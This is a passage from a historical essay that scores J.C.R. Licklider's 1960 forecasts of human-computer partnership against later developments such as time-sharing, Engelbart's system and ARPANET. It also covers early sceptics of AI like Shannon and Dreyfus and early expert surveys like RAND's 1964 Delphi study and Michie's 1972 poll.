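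Licklider set B at five years, but elsewhere in the paper he expected a fully equipped centre for this kind of work to be 10 or 15 years away. The table gives the years of use if building takes five years and if it takes 15.

| Years until machines think alone | Years of use if building takes 5 | Years of use if building takes 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | None |
| 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 500 | 495 | 485 |

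Somebody who expected thinking machines in 20 years could build the human-computer partnership without regretting it even if the machines took 500 years, but the work would be pointless if they arrived in four. The case for building it therefore depends only on the fairly weak belief that thinking machines will not arrive very soon.

Even bold forecasters in 1960 could accept that. Good's range for the arrival of a really useful artificial brain began in 1972, which left five years to develop human-computer collaboration and seven to use it. Someone who thought such a machine was equally likely to arrive in 4 years or 20 should still have expected an average of seven and a half years of use. This is probably why Licklider could be relaxed about whether the 15 years would turn out to be 10 or 500.

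The comparison of L with B leaves out cost. If building the partnership cost as much as three years of its benefits were worth, the investment would pay off only if machines took more than eight years, rather than more than five, to match human intellectual work. But people could benefit before the whole system was finished, because a better display or a faster way of finding articles would be useful by itself.

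A more serious difficulty is that L and B may not be independent. Some of the things Licklider wanted, such as computers that understand speech and recognise patterns, are themselves problems in AI. Both the partnership and the thinking machine would be late if these problems proved very hard. Both might come early if the problems proved easy, and the interim between them could then be short even though L was larger than B. Licklider partly avoided this difficulty because some of the things he wanted, such as time-sharing and better displays, needed no progress in AI.

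Ivan Sutherland, who succeeded Licklider as head of the Pentagon office that funded much of American computing research, raised another objection in 1965. He imagined a laboratory in which mathematicians proved theorems with a computer's help, and argued that it would become useless if AI researchers built a machine that proved new theorems by itself. That would be true only once such a machine existed, which Sutherland too expected to be in the distant future.

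This forecast matters only if computers can help people think. If they can't, L − B is just the number of years in which people have expensive computers that are of little use to them. Licklider recognised that he had assumed computers could help, and he tried to justify the assumption with a study of his own work.

### A record of one researcher's working hours

Licklider could find no study that broke scientific work into timed activities, as factory engineers did with manual work. In the spring and summer of 1957, he therefore used himself as the subject and tried to record what "one moderately technical person" did during working hours. He soon found that his main activity was keeping records, so he recorded less detail than he had planned.

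Licklider spent about 85 per cent of what he called his thinking time getting into a position to think, decide or learn something. He spent more time obtaining information than digesting it. When he compared six experiments on how background noise affects people's understanding of speech, he had to calculate for several hours to make the results comparable, because no two of the experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He also spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and saw the relationships at once when the graphs were ready.

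The 85 per cent figure limits how much a computer could have helped him. In a 40-hour week of such work, he would spend 34 hours preparing and 6 hours thinking. A computer that made the preparation ten times faster would cut the 34 hours to 3.4, so the same work would take 9.4 hours, an uplift of about 4.3 times. If the computer did all the preparation instantly, the 6 hours of thinking would remain, and the uplift would be about 6.7 times.

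These figures depend heavily on the 85 per cent. If preparation took only half the week, doing it ten times as fast would make the work as a whole 1.8 times as fast, and no computer could make it more than twice as fast without also speeding up the thinking.

Licklider recorded only his own time, over a few months, so the record cannot show that 85 per cent was typical. He had a stake in the result, because in the same year he sent the Air Force a proposal for a network of computers to help scientists think. He also decided what counted as preparing and what counted as thinking, though the two can overlap, as when a scientist notices something odd in the data while plotting a graph by hand. He acknowledged the limits of his sample, and hoped that his way of spending time was not typical but feared that it was.

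Licklider's record is evidence that at least one capable researcher spent a great deal of time on work that a machine could in principle do. His account of the six experiments is more persuasive than the percentage, because most people who have worked with data from several sources will recognise it. The record also understates the possible benefit of a computer, because Licklider admitted that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical labour it needed, rather than by whether he was clever enough to do it. A computer could have let him take on problems he had not attempted, and counting the hours saved on the old problems would not measure that benefit.

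Licklider's record of his working time is not evidence of how long the period of collaboration would last. A researcher who spends 85 per cent of the week on clerical work could benefit from a computer whether that period lasted 15 years or 500.

### Who would do what

Licklider based his division of labour on the differences between people and the computers of 1960. People took in information slowly and with errors, but their nervous systems did many things at once, and they could change their plans when they learned something new. Computers were fast and accurate, but they performed only one or a few elementary operations at a time and followed a program written beforehand.

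Licklider expected people to set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses and judge the results. They would also remember, for example, that somebody had done possibly relevant work in about 1947, and have an idea which journal had printed it. Their contributions would be approximate and fallible, but would guide the work. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test it against data, run simulations, plot graphs and look things up. It would also make elementary evaluations of possible courses of action when there was enough information for a formal statistical analysis.

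Licklider also assigned people the job of handling unlikely events. Each event may be so improbable that no programmer prepares for it, but the chance that at least one will happen is often too high to ignore. If a system can go wrong in 1,000 unrelated ways, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance on any given day, something will go wrong on nearly one day in ten.

Two of Licklider's remarks show that he did not think this division of labor was permanent. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He also wanted the computer to do as much diagnosis, pattern matching and recognition of relevant material as it usefully could, although he expected it to be clearly the junior partner in those tasks. His forecast of an interim period requires only that people and computers both keep contributing, even if some tasks move from one to the other.

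Licklider also meant the division of labor to change the kinds of problems people used computers for. A programmer in 1960 had to foresee every alternative, so computers were useful mainly for problems that somebody had already formulated. Licklider wanted computers to help people formulate problems, through trial and error in which the computer exposed flaws in a person's reasoning or revealed unexpected consequences.

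Licklider also wanted computers to keep up with events. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer calculates for 47 seconds, and the commander gets a sheet of paper 20 feet long. The numbers on it only suggest a tactic that needs further simulation, and by then the battle is over. Little of this delay is computing time, so a faster processor alone would not have helped the commander much.

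### The five prerequisites

Licklider said plainly that the equipment for such a partnership did not exist and that nobody had written the programs. He discussed five obstacles.

*Speed and cost.* A large computer was too fast and too expensive to work with one person, but engineers were already developing time-sharing.

Licklider wrote that storing any sizeable part of the technical literature in computer memory would take billions of bits and, unless prices changed markedly, billions of dollars. He expected cheaper kinds of permanent memory to become important. A computer could write to some of these once and never erase them, while others would be read-only and come with published material already stored.

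*Memory organisation.* A person who wants an item usually knows its name or roughly what it looks like, not where the computer keeps it. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin had devised a promising scheme called the trie. To find "Egan", the computer starts at a fixed point and follows the letter E to a place in memory where it can look up G, and so on to the end of the name. Names that begin with the same letters share the first part of the path. The search takes four steps whether the memory holds a hundred names or a million, while checking a million names one by one would take half a million steps on average. A user who finds nothing under "Egan, J. P." can also go back a step or two and find "Egan, James".

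Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle. People give each other goals, but programmers had to give computers every step in order. A traveller from Boston to Los Angeles can set out without a detailed route and keep reducing the remaining distance. The General Problem Solver worked in a similar way, reducing the difference between the current state of a problem and the goal. Developing such programs further was one way to let people give computers goals, but so far they had only demonstrated the principle. A simpler way was to let users call up ready-made pieces of program by name and string them together like words in a sentence. Researchers had neglected this approach, apparently because it would have been of little use on existing computers.

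Licklider considered input and output the least advanced area. Most computers offered nothing better than an electric typewriter for direct communication, and he knew of no computer equipment as convenient as a pencil and pad or a blackboard. He wanted a desk surface on which the person and the computer could both write and draw. The computer would read hand-printed capitals, replace them with neat type, and tidy up a roughly sketched table. He also wanted a large wall display for teams, with smaller individual screens.

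Licklider also considered spoken communication with computers, because generals and company presidents could hardly leave their work to learn typing. He thought a general might need it, since he might have to make critical decisions within ten minutes. He expected a company president to want a close partnership with a computer only as a hobby, because business moved slowly enough for meetings and computer specialists could operate the machines.

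Licklider did not estimate how long each obstacle would take to overcome, so it is hard to tell how he arrived at five years for developing the whole partnership. He may have meant a first working version without speech or a large library.

### Three smaller forecasts

The paper contains three more specific forecasts, which turned out very unevenly.

| Forecast | Date | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|
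| A "thinking center" that combines a library with interactive computing, and a network of such centres | 1970 to 1975 | The date is for a centre, with none for the network |
| A machine that recognises about 2,000 spoken words | About 1965 | Clear speech, as in dictation, without an unusual accent |
| Computers will not store all scientific and technical papers whole | None | They may store the numerical parts and the references |

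High-capacity lines would connect the thinking centres to one another, and leased lines would connect them to individual users. Licklider proposed this network partly because many users could share the cost of the enormous memories and elaborate programs.

Licklider thought that a close partnership using speech would need a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, half of them basic English and half technical terms. Laboratories had already recognised spoken digits with 98 per cent accuracy, but no machine had come close to 2,000 words, and specialists agreed that nobody could yet build one that would. Several organisations would nevertheless have been happy to attempt it in five years. Two or three years earlier, the expected wait for a large vocabulary had been 10 or 15 years. The estimate had fallen because researchers hoped that computers would speed up the study of speech, and some felt that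 clever programs could recognise words without much knowledge of how speech works.

Licklider was much less optimistic about storing papers, a limitation he called "the first thing to face". He expected printed books to remain important and hoped that computers would help people find, deliver and return them. He set no end date for his forecast that computers would not store the papers whole, so it could fail in any later year.

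## How interactive computing turned out, 1960 to 1980

In 1962, two years after Licklider published his forecast, the director of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funded long-range research for the Pentagon, asked him to set up a computing programme. This gave him the chance to fund the work needed to fulfil his forecast. The programme was one of ARPA's smaller ones, but Robert Taylor, who ran it from 1966, writes in the preface to Digital Equipment Corporation's *In Memoriam* (1990) that it spent more on computer research than all other government-supported agencies together. Taylor was writing a tribute to a friend, but historians also say the programme's computer research budget was larger than any other federal agency's.

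The military wanted computers for command and control, which meant following a battle and directing forces. A 1961 study that led to the programme did not mention time-sharing, but eight of the first nine organisations that Licklider funded were working on it. Four of the nine also received money for AI, including Newell's group in Pittsburgh, McCarthy's at Stanford and Minsky's at MIT. The same office was funding both human-computer collaboration and research that might eventually make it unnecessary.

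### Time-sharing and Project MAC

According to Taylor, most computer manufacturers and directors of computer centres argued that time-sharing used machines inefficiently. They were partly right, because switching between users takes some of the computer's time. Licklider cared about the users' time as well. A program might have ten errors, each of which appeared only after the programmer had corrected the one before. If the computer centre returned results once a day, finding them all would take ten days. At a time-shared terminal, the programmer could correct an error and run the program again within minutes.

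Project MAC, the largest of the new projects, began at MIT in 1963. Its users typed commands at terminals and kept their programs and data in the computer, so they could run a colleague's program without carrying a box of punched cards across campus. By 1968 a large time-sharing system could typically support 20 to 30 people at once. The leading systems, at MIT, Berkeley and the System Development Corporation in California, had only about a thousand users in total.

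### Drawing, writing and sharing

Ivan Sutherland's drawing program Sketchpad, completed at MIT in 1963, gave a better idea of the partnership Licklider wanted. Sutherland drew on a screen with a light pen and could tell the program to keep two lines parallel or equal in length. When he moved one part of a drawing, the program adjusted the others to satisfy those conditions. With batch processing, an engineer had to describe a shape in numbers, wait for a plot and start again if it looked wrong.

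Sketchpad ran on the TX-2, an experimental computer at Lincoln Laboratory that people used directly, one at a time. Early time-sharing systems could not support displays like Sketchpad's, and most of their users had only a typewriter terminal. Licklider greatly admired Sketchpad, but he put time-sharing first when he had to choose.

In a 1962 report, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed to study a person and that person's tools, methods and training as one system. He imagined a writing machine that made it easy to reuse old drafts. A writer who could easily rearrange a text would try more arrangements and might come to organise ideas differently, which would be a greater benefit than faster typing. Engelbart wanted a local computer for this research. Licklider agreed to fund him but asked him to connect a display to a time-shared machine in Santa Monica,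 hundreds of miles away. Engelbart lost most of a year as a result, and later called the first year very unproductive.

By early 1968 Engelbart had a working system, and Licklider and Taylor attended a project meeting that used it, which they described in *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968). Six monitors stood in the middle of a square of tables. Each speaker's outline appeared on the screens, and the speaker could call up the files behind any line of it. Anyone at the table could move a pointer on all the screens with a mouse, which Engelbart had invented. Licklider and Taylor thought the group did in two days what might normally have taken a week. If that means five working days, the group worked 2.5 times as fast as usual, but this is the impression of two enthusiasts, with no similar meeting for comparison.

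That December, Engelbart demonstrated the system at a computing conference in San Francisco. He rearranged lists, followed links between documents and edited a text with a colleague about thirty miles away, whose face appeared on the screen. Batch processing offered nothing comparable, because documents were not normally stored in the computer.

### Networks and personal machines

Time-sharing let people share programs only if they used the same computer. Programmers elsewhere usually had to rewrite a program for their own machine, which cost about as much as starting from scratch. An experiment in the 1960s connected the TX-2 computer in Massachusetts to one in Santa Monica, California, so a person at the TX-2 could use a program there that would have been too expensive to translate.

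Telephone companies charged for at least a minute of continuous connection, though a person at a terminal sends only occasional short bursts. Licklider and Taylor therefore described a network in which a small computer at each site would store and forward messages, so that many users could share a line. These small computers could also correct or resend messages damaged on the way. ARPA was already planning such a network for 14 computers. The ARPANET's first connection, between Los Angeles and the Stanford Research Institute, worked in October 1969. Researchers could now use a distant machine from their own terminals, and from the early 1970s they could send each other email.

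Taylor moved to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. In 1973 researchers there built the Alto, a single-user computer with a mouse and a screen that could show a page much as it would look on paper. Its user could write and illustrate a document, print it and send it to a colleague over a local network, without competing with anyone for the processor.

The Alto also removed the reason for time-sharing, which was cost. In 1968 Licklider and Taylor still believed that researchers could not develop interactive systems on small machines. Yet they reported that the costs of processing and storage had been halving at least every two years for two decades. At that rate, prices would fall by a factor of 32 in ten years, so each of 30 people sharing a computer in 1968 could expect to afford a whole one by about 1978. Companies began selling ready-made personal computers to the public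 in 1977.

### How the forecasts of 1960 turned out

| Forecast | Date named | What happened | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working partnership between people and computers | About 1965 | Sketchpad in 1963, Engelbart's fuller system in 1968 | 0 to 3 late |
| A thinking centre | 1970 to 1975 | Time-sharing in the 1960s, online searches of medical references from 1971 | About 0 |
| A network of thinking centres | None | ARPANET from 1969 | No date to score |
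| Recognition of 2,000 spoken words | About 1965 | 1,011 words in 1976, 20,000 in the mid-1980s | 20 to 32 late |
| Computers will not store all papers whole | None | Most major journals were online by the early 2000s | Wrong, but no date to score |
| Company presidents will want a partnership only as a hobby | None | Managers adopted personal computers in the 1980s | Wrong, but no date to score |
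| Machines alone do much military thinking | 1980 | Not by 1980 | Late, by a disputed amount |

The score for the thinking centre is generous, because nobody opened a building that combined a research library with Project MAC. But a doctor's librarian could search medical references through a terminal, and Licklider had expected computers to hold references rather than whole papers. If the forecast required the papers themselves on the screen, it would be 20 to 30 years late.

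Speech recognition gives a clearer result. ARPA began a five-year programme in 1971 with a target of 1,000 words, half the number Licklider had hoped for by about 1965. In 1976 the Harpy program at Carnegie Mellon University met the target with 1,011 words and understood about 95 per cent of test sentences. It managed this partly because its grammar allowed only a limited set of sentences, which greatly reduced the possibilities it had to search. In the mid-1980s IBM researchers built a dictation machine for 20,000 words, but speakers had to pause after each one. Dictation programs that accepted a large vocabulary without pauses went on general sale in 1997. Licklider's date was thus about 20 years too early if pauses are acceptable and about 32 years too early if they are not.

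Licklider was wrong about documents because he mentioned that memory prices might change markedly but ignored that possibility in his conclusion. He estimated billions of dollars for billions of bits, or roughly a dollar a bit. At that price, a billion bits, enough for about 2,500 papers of 50,000 characters each, would cost $1 billion. If the price halves every two years, the same storage costs about $1 million after 20 years and less than $1,000 after 40. Disk storage in 2000 was cheaper still. By his own 1968 account, prices had been falling this quickly since the late 1940s, so the trend was already under way when he wrote the 1960 paper.

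None of these scores settles Licklider's main claim, that people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. There were some good examples by 1980, such as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map. They used a computer to check far more cases than anyone could reasonably check by hand. But many of the period's leading scientists still did their most important work without an interactive computer. People and computers were working together roughly when Licklider expected, but they came to dominate intellectual work later, if at all.

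### The forecasts of 1965 and 1968

In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), Licklider looked ahead to the year 2000. He used the name "procognitive systems" for computer networks that would help people find, organise and use knowledge. In 1960 he had doubted that computers would store whole papers, but he now wanted to replace the printed book as the basis of the library. He assumed that an average person in 2000 might rent a computer console, or spend as much on one as people spent on a car in the 1960s. The Council on Library Resources funded the study behind the book, and *Procognitive Systems* (Smith, 2015) discusses the role of the council and its president, Verner Clapp.

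Three years later, he and Taylor gave nearer dates for networks. These were the earliest dates they thought possible, so they are easier to get right than a median forecast.

| Forecast | Date named | What happened | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal consoles for average people (1965) | 2000 | About half of American households had a computer, for much less than the price of a car | About 0 |
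| Significant experimental use of interactive networks (1968) | 1970 at the earliest | ARPANET had about 15 sites in 1971 | About 1 late |
| Operational networks of critical size (1968) | 1974 at the earliest, if everyone joined in | Regular use by researchers in the mid-1970s, by the public in the 1990s | 0 to 1 late for researchers, about 20 for the public |
| Processing costs fall to an eighth (1968) | 1974 | Costs kept falling at roughly the expected rate | About 0 |
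| Communication by computer becomes more effective than meeting (1968) | "In a few years" | People still disagreed fifty years later | No agreed measure |
| Purely business trips become rare (1968) | None | Business travel was still a large industry in 2019 | Wrong for at least 50 years |

The forecast about travel failed although its arithmetic was reasonable. Licklider and Taylor estimated that an hour of communication by computer would cost $16 per person, including $4 for a console, $5 for processing, $2.80 for storage, $3 for transmission and $1 for software. A day in Washington for someone from Boston cost $64 in fares and took four hours of travelling, which they also valued at $16 an hour. The total was $128 for eight working hours, or $16 an hour. Since computing was getting cheaper, communicating by computer should soon have cost less than travelling. But they assumed that people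 travel mainly to exchange information and to work on shared plans and models. People also travel to win a client's trust or to inspect a factory, and cheaper computing does little to replace those trips.

They worried about the price of transmission, which was falling much more slowly than the price of processing, and expected it to be the largest cost within six years. They also worried about consoles, because no company would mass-produce a cheap one until there was a mass market, which itself depended on cheap consoles. These concerns help explain why researchers had networks two decades before the public did.

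Other predictions in the 1968 paper had no dates. An OLIVER, a program named after the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, would take notes on what its owner read and bought, learn who the owner's friends were and deal with minor business. Nobody had built a program with anything like this range by 1980. The paper ends by predicting, surely as a joke, that unemployment will disappear forever because the whole world will be busy debugging software.

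In the 1965 book, Licklider repeated a maxim that people overestimate what can happen in one year and underestimate what can happen in five or ten. His own errors partly fit the maxim, since he overestimated what speech research would achieve in five years and underestimated how far memory prices would fall over several decades.

### What later readers made of the 1960 paper

By 1990 Taylor was treating the paper as a plan that had worked. He wrote that it had guided decades of research, and he credited Licklider, more than anyone else, with replacing batch processing. Taylor had helped carry out the plan, so he was hardly neutral. He also left out that Licklider's preference for time-sharing held back Engelbart's first year of work.

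In December 2023, the AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy judged Licklider's predictions one by one in *Licklider 1960* (Karpathy, 2023). He concluded that Licklider had been right about a long period of augmentation. For most of the 64 years he counted since the paper, computers had done the busywork while people did the thinking. He thought computers had begun to make a difference to thinking in a general and economically important way only in about the last year. He compared the thinking centre to cloud computing, in which people rent time on distant machines, but noted that many tasks had moved to cheap personal computers.

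Karpathy was much harsher about the AI programs that had impressed Licklider. He called them false starts because researchers wrote out knowledge by hand as logical rules and the programs searched for conclusions. The large language models he considered most promising in 2023 were out of reach in 1960, because computers were far too slow and trillions of words of digitised text did not exist. If this is right, a researcher in 1960 could not have built them sooner just by choosing a better method.

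He also laughed at the Air Force estimate of 1980 and doubted that machines were doing the military thinking even in 2023. If he is right, the estimate was at least 43 years too early. But he was considering military decisions, while Licklider wrote of "much thinking or problem solving", which could include analysing intelligence or planning supplies. A scorer who counts those tasks might choose an earlier year.

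Karpathy wrote that speech recognition took 62 years instead of the five Licklider forecast. That is a fair measure of how long ordinary users waited for speech recognition good enough for casual use, but it overstates the error in the forecast, which concerned clear dictation with 2,000 words. Karpathy is more accurate about the pen. Licklider expected people to write and draw on a shared surface because they already worked that way with paper, but for decades most of them used a keyboard and mouse. Karpathy is less fair in suggesting that Licklider mainly imagined teams around a large display, since the paper also describes a desk-sized surface for one person.

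### Why forecasts of tools did better

The dated forecasts about computing tools were more accurate than those about machine intelligence. On a generous reading, the human-computer partnership, the thinking centre, the first networks and the personal console arrived within about three years of their forecast dates. Speech recognition and military thinking by machines were decades late. The sample is small, and selection bias favours Licklider, whom people remember partly because so much of what he described came about.

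One explanation is that the forecasters controlled the funding. When Taylor wrote in 1968 that experimental networks were at least two years away, he was running the office that was about to pay for one. His date was closer to a schedule for his own project than to a prediction about other people's work. Funding cannot be the whole explanation, because the same office also funded AI from the start, often at the same universities, and that research did not produce machines that could think.

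A better explanation is that tool builders knew what they had to build. Time-sharing needed a processor, a clock to interrupt it, enough memory and a way to keep users from damaging each other's programs. All of these existed in some form by 1960, so the builders mainly had to combine them and make them cheaper. Nobody could write a similar list for understanding speech, let alone for human-level machine intelligence. Progress on tools was also easier to measure. Licklider's first experimental time-sharing system served two people, and within a decade large systems served 20 to 30. When a program proved 38 theorems, nobody could tell from that how far it was from doing a mathematician's job.

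The speech programme of the 1970s suggests that this difference matters more than whether the goal is a tool or a mind. Researchers met a five-year target on time, on a problem that had proved too hard for the optimists of 1960, because ARPA had fixed the vocabulary, the permitted error rate and the kind of sentences, making the task much narrower than ordinary conversation. Licklider's storage forecast, by contrast, concerned a tool whose parts engineers knew, but it was badly wrong because he did not extrapolate the falling price of memory.

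## Critics, early surveys and the retreat from dates, 1961 to 1990

In the early 1960s, several respected scientists doubted that anyone could list the parts needed to build a thinking machine, as the builders of time-sharing could for their systems. Later writers rarely quote these scientists, probably because most of them gave no dates that could prove wrong.

### Pierce and Shannon in 1961

In 1961 MIT marked its centenary with talks on the future of computing. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, spoke on what computers should be doing, and Claude Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, commented. Both were more cautious than McCarthy and Minsky. Pierce pointed out that computers were good at long numerical calculations but unusually awkward at recognising patterns or exercising judgement. Shannon explained more fully, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes at length.

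Optimists argued that a computer can imitate any other machine, so if the brain is a machine, a computer can imitate the brain. Shannon accepted this but saw two problems. A machine that imitates another usually runs much more slowly than the original. The programmer also needs an exact description of the machine to be imitated, and nobody had one for the brain.

Shannon also thought that brains and computers worked very differently. One wrong connection could stop a computer, but a brain kept working with many faulty parts. A computer did one small operation at a time, while much of the brain was active at once. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which no component had a simple job that anyone could describe.

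A friend of Shannon's had charted scientists from those who saw computers as glorified slide rules to those who thought they were already almost thinking, and had put Shannon slightly nearer the second group. Shannon placed Pierce close to the middle. Shannon and Pierce disagreed with the optimists about whether existing machines and methods would be enough.

Some forecasts Shannon made in 1963 are easier to score. He expected programs that used rules of thumb to bring remarkable advances within 10 or 20 years, but nothing spectacular in that time from simulated networks of nerve cells unless biologists made a breakthrough. These networks had at most a few thousand cells, while he estimated that the brain had ten billion. He was right about the networks, which had few practical uses by 1983. Whether the advances in rule-of-thumb programs were "remarkable" is a matter of opinion.

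The librarian Mortimer Taube was a less careful critic. He argued in a 1961 book that machines could not be intelligent because of Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent system of formal rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Muehlhauser objects that Taube never explained why the same limit would not apply to brains.

### Dreyfus's argument

The best-known critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation recruited him through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate the AI research led by Newell and Simon. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that the field had stalled for fundamental reasons.

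He found the same pattern of early success and later disappointment in most of the field. A draughts program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Researchers had a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five government agencies then spent about $16 million on translation without good results. The cybernetics researcher W.R. Ashby had praised the geometry program for discovering a new proof about triangles with two equal sides, but the Greek mathematician Pappus had apparently published the same proof around AD 300.

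Dreyfus also collected short-range forecasts that had already failed. In 1957 the translation researcher Erwin Reifler expected that within about two years a device would be able to read a whole printed page. In 1959 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel reported that the best estimates put a versatile print reader five years away. The first commercial machine to read many ordinary typefaces came in 1976, about 12 years later than those estimates implied. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who wrote the geometry program, claimed that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. These failures are stronger evidence of overconfidence than the forecasts about general intelligence, because the targets were much narrower and the dates much closer.

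AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. The climber is closer to the moon, but he cannot keep climbing beyond the top of the tree. People later called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", mistaking success on a simple case for a first step towards solving the general one. *Fortune* magazine used the name in a 1982 article about AI.

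The comparison is fair only if hard problems need something that easy ones don't. Dreyfus argued that they need three human abilities the programs lacked.

A chess player notices an undefended rook and only then calculates what to do about it. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player cannot have found the rook by searching every possibility. Dreyfus thought the player relied on "fringe consciousness", in which cues from the whole board guide the player's attention without the player examining each one.

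*Telling the essential from the inessential.* Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned its solutions to logic problems by ignoring unimportant details. But the programmers supplied the insight, because they themselves sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones.

*Tolerance of ambiguity.* Bar-Hillel imagined a story in which a child looks for a toy box and finds it, and which includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, because people know far too many facts for anyone to list. Dreyfus added that people make words only as precise as they need to be. "Stand near me" may mean within reach to a child in a crowd, and a mile away to a scientist at a bomb test.

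He thought more rules would not help. A person betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but an allergy or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner might decide the race. A program would never finish if it checked every such possibility, but if it ignored them it would sometimes lose to an intelligent gambler. The programmer could add rules for deciding which facts matter, but would then need further rules for deciding when to apply those.

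Dreyfus considered the reply that a computer could simulate the brain itself. He accepted this in principle, as Shannon had, but dismissed it in practice because nobody knew the necessary equations and solving them would take far too long. He then divided intelligent activity into four areas.

| Area | Examples | Forecast for digital computers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word dictionaries | Suitable | Already working in 1965 |
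| Simple formal problems | Draughts, easy logic | Further progress | Further progress |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, go, hard mathematics | Very limited progress | Machines eventually beat the best players at chess and go |
| Informal activity | Ordinary language, varied patterns | No real success | Large language models handle ordinary language well |

His practical advice was to combine people and computers. He wrote that a chess player who picked out the interesting part of the board and let a machine calculate the moves would be "a formidable opponent". He thought machines with the three human abilities would have to come later and would not be digital. Pierce and Bar-Hillel had also called for work on human-computer symbiosis. Licklider, an AI enthusiast, had proposed much the same division of labour, so people who disagreed about the future of AI could still agree about what to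 build next.

### The replies and the verdict of later events

Brey reports that Newell and Simon vigorously criticised Dreyfus's paper. Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, wrote a long reply in 1968, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how a program might do something as evidence that no program could. Papert also thought that blaming Simon for exaggerated claims about AI was defamatory, and that Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play draughts but not chess was a muddle.

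Papert was right about chess. Both games have a finite board and exact rules, and they differ mainly in the number of possibilities to search. Dreyfus admitted that this was a difference of degree but claimed that it became a difference of kind in practice. Faster computers and better search programs gradually removed that practical difference. In 1967 an MIT program, Mac Hack, beat Dreyfus, two years after he had written that no program could play even amateur chess. The loss cast doubt on his claim that the limit was near, though it did not refute his description of the programs of 1965.

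Hubert Dreyfus was closer to being right about language. Programmers never wrote down enough rules to translate well or to understand ordinary speech, and common-sense knowledge was a large part of the difficulty. In a later essay, he and his brother described two rival schools of AI, one that solved problems with symbols and logic and another that simulated nerve cells and learned through statistics. Large language models come from the second school. They easily handle Bar-Hillel's example of the word "pen", and no single component has a simple job, much as Shannon had suggested. But they run on digital computers, which Dreyfus had ruled out.

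Muehlhauser finds the critique impressive in hindsight. He argues that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. That reading is generous, because Dreyfus called for machines of "an entirely different sort" and expected them to be non-digital. He correctly predicted that the methods of 1965 would fail at informal tasks, but wrongly concluded that no practical digital method could succeed.

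### RAND's group forecast of 1964

RAND published a much more hopeful group forecast a year before it published Dreyfus's paper. Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the Delphi method, developed by RAND researchers, to look up to fifty years ahead in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, including 42 RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects from automation to weapons, each went through four rounds about two months apart. Each panel averaged only 14 or 15 respondents per round, so each median depends on few opinions.

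The automation panel estimated when a machine would be able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. "Understand" meant only that it could answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. In the second-to-last round, the median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the final round, the median was 1990 and the range was 1984 to 2000. The experts became more confident as their median moved further from the truth, although clearer wording probably accounts for some of the agreement.

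The panels also considered "man-machine symbiosis", by which they meant a direct electromechanical link between a brain and a computer that extended the person's intelligence, not Licklider's partnership through screens and keyboards. The automation panel's median date was 2010, and the middle half of its answers ranged from 1985 to 2600. The science panel's median was 2020, and the middle half of its answers ranged from 1990 to "never".

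By 2026 brain implants had let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but none had extended a person's intelligence. The IQ forecast is harder to judge. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of a standard adult IQ test and put its score at 155. That result would make the median forecast 33 years too early, and the error was larger if the machine also had to handle the diagrams. ChatGPT's training data, drawn from much of the internet, may also have included similar questions, so its score is weaker evidence of intelligence than a person's would be.

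Gordon and Helmer asked three panels for the year by which each event had an even chance of happening, and the year by which they were 90 per cent confident it would have happened. The 90 per cent year was typically 1.8 times as far away. The median for the IQ machine was 26 years ahead, so on this pattern the panel would have been 90 per cent confident of seeing it by about 2011 (1964 + 26 × 1.8), but no such machine existed by then.

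Agreement among the experts was a poor guide to the accuracy of the IQ machine forecast. Across the study, the middle half of the answers typically spanned about as many years as separated 1964 from the median date. For an event 26 years away, that would be a range of 26 years, but the final range for the IQ machine was only 16. Gordon and Helmer did not claim that their forecasts were reliable. They also regretted not pressing people with unusual opinions for their reasons, since a median can hide the opinion of the one expert who is right.

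### Michie's survey of 1972

The best early evidence of what AI researchers themselves believed comes from a 1972 survey by Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when they expected computing systems with adult human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27 per cent chose 20 years or less, 32 per cent chose 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent chose more than 50 (the total is 101 because of rounding).

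| Group forecast | Date | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: IQ above 150 | 1990 | About 155 on verbal questions in 2023 | At least 33 years too early |
| RAND automation panel: direct brain link | 2010 | None by 2026 | At least 16 years too early |
| RAND science panel: direct brain link | 2020 | None by 2026 | At least 6 years too early |
| Michie: 27 per cent | By 1992 | No adult human-level system | Wrong |
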